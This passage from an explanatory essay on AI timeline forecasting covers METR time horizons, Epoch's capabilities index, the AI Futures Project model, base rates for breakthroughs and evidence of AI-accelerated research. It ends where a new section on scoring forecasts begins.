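The measure that AI forecasters use most is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's chance of success p falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

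p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time people need and β controls how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h doubles every D months, it will reach a required length H after D × log₂(H / h) months.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one work week in November 2026, citing the news site The Information. The table takes a work week as 40 hours, a working month as 167 and a working year as 2,000.

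| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |

Both doubling times have some support. The horizon doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to early 2025, and has doubled roughly every four months since then.

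The required horizon is harder to estimate. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated the horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. That range covers almost 14 doublings, or more than four and a half years of progress even at the faster pace. The required horizon could be very long because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. An AI might need a horizon of years on them before it could handle a six-month project at a company.

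Older forecasts had the same difficulty. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, by extrapolating when computers would match his estimate of the human brain's computing power. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Computers did keep getting faster, but the level of computing power he had chosen as the threshold was a guess.

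The shape of the curve can matter more than either number. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40% to 45% to growth that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 × 10 = 45 months.

On a curve starting in March 2025, the horizon would become infinite in December 2028, so the forecast would hardly depend on whether the milestone required a horizon of a year or a century. The argument for such a curve is that going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier, at least for people, than going from one-day to two-day projects. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

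Today's level is uncertain too. In February 2026, METR (2026) explained that its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, which made it hard to tell the best models apart. The following month, Cotra (2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would move the dates in the table by about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tended to recruit stronger people for harder tasks. Those tasks would then seem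 shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

### Breakthroughs inside a smooth line

Suppose every AI method doubles the horizon four times and then yields no further gains. As long as somebody finds a new method before the old one runs out, the chart will show steady exponential growth, with no sign of where one method replaced another. Now suppose the newest method has just begun. Present methods are enough to reach a month-long horizon, which is two doublings away, but a year-long horizon is almost six doublings away and needs another discovery. The calculation in the table treats both horizons the same way.

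Anyone who extends the trend line therefore assumes that discoveries will keep coming about as often, and helping about as much, as before. Someone who believes the commenter's claims that a breakthrough is necessary can accept the same chart and dates, and expect the breakthrough to come in time.

METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and as far as outsiders know, so is every later model in it. The trend spans several advances, including tuning with human ratings and chain of thought, but none as large as the transformer, so it doesn't show how an advance of that size would change the slope. Still, seven years of rapid growth without another such advance is some evidence against the commenter, because growth at that pace apparently didn't depend on one.

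Estimates of how long such a trend will last are mostly guesswork. AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already run. The rule gives about seven more years for the trend since 2019, or two to three if applied only to the faster growth since 2024.

### The change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how a change of method affects a trend. Developers train them with reinforcement learning and began releasing them in September 2024.

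Epoch AI measures general progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score half marks. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and compare models that never took the same test. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points.

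In December 2025 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's measure also sped up, though the estimates differ. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year before 2024.

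Part of the change could come from how progress is measured. "Twice as fast" on Epoch's index assumes that ten points are an equally big step anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the corresponding assumption for METR's measure, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that easier range between 2023 and late 2024. Some of the growth up to then therefore required less improvement in ability than the same growth would later, but this can't explain why the horizon grew even faster in 2025, when each doubling had become harder.

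Forecasters who accept that the speed-up is real disagree about its cause. Some think reasoning was a new paradigm, with its own way of turning computing power into ability. Bob McGrew's list of the field's main trends put reasoning alongside transformers and pretraining. If so, extrapolation would look fragile, since a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted too little progress. Epoch noted that the timing roughly matched the rise of reasoning models, but its best estimate puts the change five months before the first of them came out. Better pretraining and tuning may have contributed.

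Others see an extension of the old paradigm. The networks were still transformers pretrained on human text, and developers had used reinforcement learning to tune chatbots since before ChatGPT. If they are right, an advance much smaller than the transformer almost doubled the pace of progress on Epoch's index. That would weaken claims that a milestone requires a breakthrough, because those claims assume smaller advances won't be enough.

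The boost may also be real but temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts out using 1% of the computing power that goes into pretraining. A company can multiply it by ten while increasing total computing power by only 9%. Multiplying it by ten again roughly doubles the total, and after that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's whole supply of chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also leaned toward this view in December 2025 and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

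The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal's article still gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in September Epoch put the rise in its index at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Reinforcement learning now uses as much computing power as pretraining in some models, according to Genewein and colleagues, so the slowdown should have begun to show. Something else may have offset it, and the most discussed candidate is AI's contribution to AI research.

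### A model in which AI speeds up research

A straight line on a chart leaves that contribution out. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built a model to include it. The forecasting model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company uses the same chips but makes its training methods three times as efficient, its effective compute triples.

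The model bases training compute on a projection of how many chips the leading company will have. Software efficiency depends on human researchers, AI labor and the computing power available for experiments. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the work, which speeds up software research and increases effective compute further. Three things slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips however quickly someone writes the code for them, and the supply of chips and staff may grow more slowly than it has so far. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and many of these values are intuitive guesses.

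Its first milestone is the automated coder. In a later wording, this is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group originally estimated the effective compute needed to reach this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a required length.

The model splits the research speed-up into two parts. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, makes each experiment more valuable. An AI that matches the best human researchers in both taste and coding is a superhuman AI researcher, and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.

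The model does not represent a missing paradigm separately. It treats new ideas as ordinary software progress, which responds smoothly to research effort. In the 2025 post, Kokotajlo asked whether new paradigms should instead have some chance each year of changing the slope. Forecasters can account for a missing paradigm only by using longer times and wider ranges, or by adjusting the result afterwards. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

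Kokotajlo took two possible gaps seriously, continual learning and data efficiency, and said he wouldn't be that surprised if the field had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubted that automating AI research required either. The workarounds for frozen weights described earlier might be enough, and lessons from all the work a company's models did for customers might make up for poor data efficiency. He expected paradigm shifts soon after research sped up.

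If he is right, the milestones could come early even if the commenter is entirely correct that they need a breakthrough. The earlier calculation for the first prediction capped the chance of the milestone by a given year at 20% plus the chance of a breakthrough by then. Automated research would raise the chance of a breakthrough, so needing one would have almost no effect on the date.

### How the dates moved

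The table covers the two forecasters who have been on the project throughout. The milestone changes over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Somewhat after 2027 (for AGI) | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
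| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their medians were already later. Lifland's time-horizon model gave 2027 for the superhuman coder, but he added several years because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

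In December 2025, the new model put that milestone three to five years later than the old one under Lifland's settings, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence about AI. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would help with research before the milestone. Lower estimates of growth in chips and staff, the inclusion of computing power for experiments, and revised time horizon estimates each added about a year.

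By April 2026 the evidence instead favored shorter timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised tasks and the strong results of three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second change is a judgment about the required horizon, which can't be derived from a trend chart.

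In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simplest version of their forecast, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. In the full model, growth can speed up as automation spreads.

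All three measures gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but he chose the required level for each measure himself, and all three had been rising during the same boom. The forecasts are also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

#### The November revision

The largest change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which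 would mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 90% increase is 72%).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use that figure of 1.7. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

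The revision undid much of the previous December's correction, which had lowered how much partly automated research was expected to help. If METR is right, the old model, despite its faulty arithmetic, was more accurate on this point than the corrected one.

But that depends on one company's recent scores. With models from all developers included, METR's factor falls to 1.4, and other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the same points fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but if a jump was combined with a smaller change in slope, the lasting acceleration would be smaller.

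How much of the speed-up comes from AI is even less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR didn't rule out more computation for experiments, which a company would naturally buy if AI made its researchers more productive. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from this that people work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 10% to 12% faster, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. His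 argument seems strong against the most extreme figures but weaker against a moderate speed-up, because OpenAI's answers may not describe Anthropic.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material could be anything from routine training details to an important new method, so outsiders can't tell whether the steeper line reflects more work on known methods or a breakthrough that has already happened.

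### Abilities without a trend line

Forecasters can extrapolate only what has been measured repeatedly, and people mostly measure tasks that are easy to score. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so scores on them may rise quickly while abilities that are harder to score lag behind.

METR has started to look for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer and more open-ended tasks were added in November, some of which call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The commenter's first three predictions require something close to this kind of judgment.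 A single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving at it, so nobody can yet say whether they are two or twenty years behind.

METR's chart also gives only a partial picture of how AI performs on work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a milestone that depends on messy real work could come 20 months later than the chart suggests if the horizon doubles every four months, or almost three years later if it doubles every seven. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would delay the milestone further.

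The last four of the seven predictions have no trend line. A model's time horizon and its score on Epoch's index don't account for whether it learned from a billion words or 27 trillion. Progress on these measures may even come from using more data, as when a company builds thousands of new practice environments for reinforcement learning, which doesn't bring models closer to learning from as little data as a human does.

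Researchers could draw the missing chart by fixing a level of performance and recording each year how little data a system needs to reach it. The best language experiments described earlier leave a gap of about 21,000-fold between the text a large model reads and the words a child encounters. Closing it would take a little over 14 halvings of the data required. The gap would close in the early 2040s at one halving a year, or in 2031 at one every four months. We can't tell from the existing results which pace is closer to the real one, because the researchers used different amounts of text and compared their methods with different standard recipes.

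## Estimating how often major breakthroughs arrive

Both trend extrapolations and the commenter's predictions depend on how often breakthroughs arrive. Estimating that rate requires first deciding how big an advance must be to count as a breakthrough. The commenter used the transformer as the standard, so the estimate should start with how significant the transformer was.

### The transformer's size in computing power

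Researchers usually measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have had to increase computation to get the same improvement with the old method. If the old method takes 100 days to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 10 days on the same chips, the gain is 10. More generally, if the old method uses computation C and the new one matches its performance with C / f(C), the gain is f(C). Writing the gain as a function of C allows for advances that help large models more than small ones.

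In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the transformer's gain over older designs from the results of about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, 103 of them transformers. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training text and date, with a fixed advantage for transformers. In the best fit, this advantage lowered the reducible loss (the part that better training could remove) by 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly as computation grows that an older design would have needed about seven times as much computation to make up the difference.

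In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments with small transformers and LSTMs. LSTMs were the leading design for text before the transformer, and they keep a running summary, which the transformer dropped. The transformer's loss fell faster with each increase in computation, so its advantage grew with scale. The researchers then extrapolated both curves to the larger amounts of computation that developers used in 2017 and 2023.

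| Source of the estimate | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, from historical records | 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
| An earlier test on English–French translation, cited by Ho and colleagues | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, easy target | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, harder target | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2017 levels of computation | 77 |
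| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2023 levels | 352 |

The largest figures are the least certain because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the biggest transformer had 29 million weights. Over that distance, a small error in a curve's slope changes the answer a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so part of the gap may come from that difference in effort.

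The two teams disagree about how much of the field's progress the transformer explains. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2014 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of that, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, and they credit the transformer with 72% of it on the same scale. Adding a better rule for balancing network size against training text, published in 2022, brings the share to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, whereas Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the history up to 2023 looks much like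 what the commenter expects of the future.

### Jared Kaplan's account of recent progress

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), two weeks after OpenAI released its own. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithms had improved so quickly in recent years that they accounted for most of the growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and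 reinforcement learning.

Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger scale, and the rest to algorithms. Their account and Kaplan's could both be right, since theirs covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. Kaplan's is harder to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that growing computation may explain most of what looks like a steady supply of new algorithms. If models kept improving quickly while training runs stayed below 10²⁶ operations, something besides bigger runs was improving them. But the same total improvement could come from a hundred small improvements or one large one, so Kaplan's account is weak evidence about whether the field needs breakthroughs.

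### What "substantially more significant" would mean

The commenter's phrase could mean twice as many doublings of efficiency as the transformer brought, which amounts to squaring its gain. The threshold would then be a gain of about 52-fold if the transformer's was 7.2-fold, about 5,900-fold if it was 77-fold, and about 124,000-fold if it was 352-fold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though each answer costs more to produce. A tenfold gain is slightly above the lowest central estimate for the transformer, but far below the higher ones and below all three thresholds.

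However, the measure has serious gaps, because it counts operations and ignores how long training takes. An LSTM must process text in order, so giving it 77 times the computation would also have made training impractically slow. Ho and colleagues similarly note that their estimate may be too low because the transformer gave developers a convenient way to use far more computing power.

Measuring gains by pretraining loss also leaves out those from reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's figures, reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, while o3 scored 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. Someone who looked only at loss might also declare a breakthrough that users had barely noticed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares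 Claude training with OpenAI's* reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its models' abilities.

For the last four predictions, progress can score as a setback on a compute-equivalent scale. The ensembles described earlier learned more from a fixed amount of text by using far more computation. If a new method learned superhuman Go from 36,500 games but needed a thousand times AlphaGo Zero's computing power, it would score as a big step backward, even though it would show the kind of learning the commenter thinks is missing.

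### Counting the years since 2017

Once somebody has settled on a size, the simplest way to estimate frequency is a rule published by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, the chance that it happens next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that, before looking at the record, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If nothing bigger than the transformer has appeared in the nine years since 2017, s is 0 and n is 9, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 11.

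For a longer period, we multiply the chances of successive years without a breakthrough. The chance that next year has none is 10/11. If it has none, the record is ten empty years long and the next chance is 11/12, and so on up to 19/20. Nearly everything in the product cancels:

10/11 × 11/12 × … × 19/20 = 10/20

So the chance of at least one breakthrough in ten years is 1 in 2. In general, after n years without one, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

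The estimate depends heavily on which advances one counts and the starting date. The table also includes a starting date of 1956, when AI became a named field. With that starting date, someone might count backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight in a neural network, as a bigger advance than the transformer.

| Record | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
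| None in the nine years since 2017 | 9% | 50% |
| One in the nine years since 2017 (reasoning models) | 18% | 76% |
| None in the 70 years since 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| One in the 70 years since 1956 (backpropagation) | 2.8% | 23% |

Counting reasoning models as a breakthrough would raise the rate and make the commenter's first prediction look much better. Reasoning models came out in September 2024, some months after the commenter's predictions, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 would have followed a breakthrough. But reasoning models would have to be substantially more significant than the transformer to count, and the estimates above don't support that.

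Even the claim that no breakthrough has arrived since 2017 is less certain than it sounds. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an advance whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in small experiments, and some advances might even make small models worse. The next breakthrough could already be described in a paper, but not yet tried at scale. The commenter doesn't specify whether a breakthrough happens when somebody publishes the idea or when somebody shows how much it helps.

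### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Since AI offers so few cases, a forecaster can look at the history of other technologies. In 2020 AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of researchers, published a study of 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the energy in explosives. The study measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events each produced a jump of more than a century, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the discovery of a ceramic superconductor in 1987. The first nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

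AI Impacts was looking for jumps and included some trends in its study because someone suspected they contained one. Jumps are therefore presumably rarer in technology as a whole than in the study.

The transformer wouldn't have made this list, because even the smaller jumps AI Impacts counted were worth at least ten years of progress. Ho and colleagues put the transformer at nearly two years, and even a 352-fold gain would be worth less than six if the computation needed halves every eight months. The transformer falls short partly because language models improve so fast. At their pace, a hundred-year jump would mean 150 halvings, or a factor of about 10⁴⁵, which no invention could deliver. The AI Impacts study therefore can't supply a base rate for the commenter's kind of breakthrough. It does suggest that technologies often improve enormously without any single huge jump, which is mild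 evidence against assuming that a distant milestone must need one.

### Combining the estimates

A forecaster who is unsure whether a milestone needs a breakthrough can combine the two possibilities. Let q be the probability that it does (an earlier calculation used the letter for the chance that a breakthrough arrives). For a deadline T, the rule is

P(milestone by T) = q × P(breakthrough by T) × P(milestone by T, given the breakthrough) + (1 − q) × P(milestone by T on the current path)

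Suppose the deadline is ten years away and q is 0.8, the commenter's confidence in the first prediction. If breakthroughs come at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Give the milestone a 0.5 chance of following in time, since a breakthrough in the ninth year would leave little time to develop it. The transformer needed five years to get from publication to ChatGPT. Finally, suppose the current path would deliver the milestone by the deadline with probability 0.9 if no breakthrough is needed. Then

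0.8 × 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.25 + 0.18 = 0.43

These values are only illustrative. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough needed (0.8) | 0.5 → 61% | 0.95 → 34% |
| Breakthrough arrives in time (0.63) | 0.2 → 26% | 0.9 → 54% |
| Milestone follows in time (0.5) | 0.2 → 28% | 0.8 → 58% |
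| Current path succeeds if enough (0.9) | 0.5 → 35% | 0.99 → 45% |

For someone who shares the commenter's 80%, the arrival of the breakthrough and the delay after it therefore matter much more than how fast present methods are improving, because that last term can contribute at most 20 percentage points. Even a forecaster who is 95% sure that a breakthrough is necessary gets 34%, which is too high to imply that the milestone is far away.

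The forecast also depends on how many breakthroughs are needed. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". If breakthroughs arrive once a decade on average, the chance of at least two in ten years is only 26%, so requiring two instead of one lowers the total probability from 43% to 28%. Hassabis's examples include better memory and more efficient context windows, which may be smaller advances than the commenter had in mind and so may arrive more often.

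### Multiplying ten steps

The same arithmetic can go badly wrong when a forecast has many steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest meant AI that could quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require use on a large scale. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met:

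- inventing the algorithms (60%)
- finding a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%)
- running it for less than $25 an hour per human equivalent (16%)
- building cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60%)
- expanding the supply of chips and power (46%)
- avoiding delays from regulation (70%), from caution prompted by AI itself (90%), from wars (70%), from pandemics (90%) and from depressions (95%)

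The product is 0.4%.

The usual objection is that such steps are correlated. In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success in the fast world but only 20% in the slow one. Each step then has a 57.5% chance overall, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, the same as the paper's result. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, because the world is fast half the time, and in the fast world all ten succeed about 60% of the time. If the first nine steps succeeded, the world would almost certainly be the fast one, and the tenth step's chance would be near 95%.

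Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that such an estimate can go wrong by ignoring alternative routes or failing to condition properly on earlier steps. They thought they had avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. Conditioning also lowered some of their probabilities, because they expected AGI to make war and regulation more likely.

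That is a fair answer to the crudest version of the objection, and the formula above suggests that leaving out a route isn't the main problem either. If there is a 50% chance that AI doesn't need to learn faster than people, because developers can copy a system that has learned slowly, the 40% for that step becomes 70%, but the total rises only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

It is less clear that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conditioned enough on earlier steps, particularly when they gave a 16% chance to running costs falling far enough. By that step, their scenario already includes AGI algorithms that learn faster than people, and such systems could presumably help cut their own running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to narrow that gap by at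 most a factor of 100 within 15 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software together make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper every year, which would amount to a factor of 100,000 in a little over eight years. The comparison is loose, because a fixed workload is much easier to make cheap than a full human replacement. Still, 16% looks low, and so the overall probability calculated from it looks low too.

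### Whether anyone can predict the rate

Genewein and colleagues would probably distrust all these calculations. They conclude that predicting "true" paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible", although they don't think forecasters should therefore ignore the possibility. A rate can be easier to predict than an idea if there are enough past events to count. Seismologists can estimate how often a region has earthquakes, without knowing the date of the next one, because they have records of many. Here the record is nine years without a breakthrough. Under Laplace's assumptions, the yearly chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 26% (a 90% range), which means a chance of 5% to 95% over a decade. The estimate of 1 in 2 is an average over this uncertainty, so on this evidence Genewein and colleagues are nearly right.

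They also expect a paradigm shift to come in response to the current paradigm hitting a ceiling. If so, the years since 2017 are a poor sample, because developers had little reason to look elsewhere while the transformer kept improving. A breakthrough would be most likely when the current approach failed, so needing one would delay a milestone less than the combining formula suggests.

The strongest reason to expect a higher rate is that AI now does part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. We can account for AI's contribution in Laplace's rule by counting years of research at the old pace instead of calendar years. If AI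 makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's assessment of Anthropic implies, the next ten years will contain 17 years of research at the old pace, and the chance of a breakthrough rises from 50% to 17/27, or 63%.

How far the rate can rise depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the company's speed-up, not METR's 80%, once one allows for extra computing power for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

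(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much research labor would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Ten years would then count as about 35 years at the original pace, and Laplace's rule would give a 35/45, or 78%, chance of a major breakthrough in that time.

AI may not have caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist noted in late 2026 that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited the first speed-up to AI doing research, because agents weren't good enough then. The second could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

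The results of Gundlach and colleagues raise another difficulty. If the best algorithms give large gains only at large scale, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips will make less progress than the historical record suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's, not with those of a decade ago. In his hypothetical example, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations performs as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using the old methods, a gain of about 3. If computation is held at the previous year's 10²⁵ operations, the gain falls only to 2.5.

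That may be right for ordinary improvements, but it is less reassuring about breakthroughs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of about 8 in small experiments to an estimated 77 at 2017 levels of computation. Thousands of AI researchers with small budgets could test the next idea of that kind and move on without noticing how good it was. The formula also treats running experiments and thinking of them as one kind of research labor. If AI multiplies the labor of running experiments much more than that of thinking of them, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected, small improvements will come faster but breakthroughs may not.

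## How a stated confidence is scored

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. If the commenter's first prediction fails, 80% may still have been sensible, because well-calibrated 80% forecasts should fail about one time in five. Judging a forecaster requires a set of forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Calibration and discrimination

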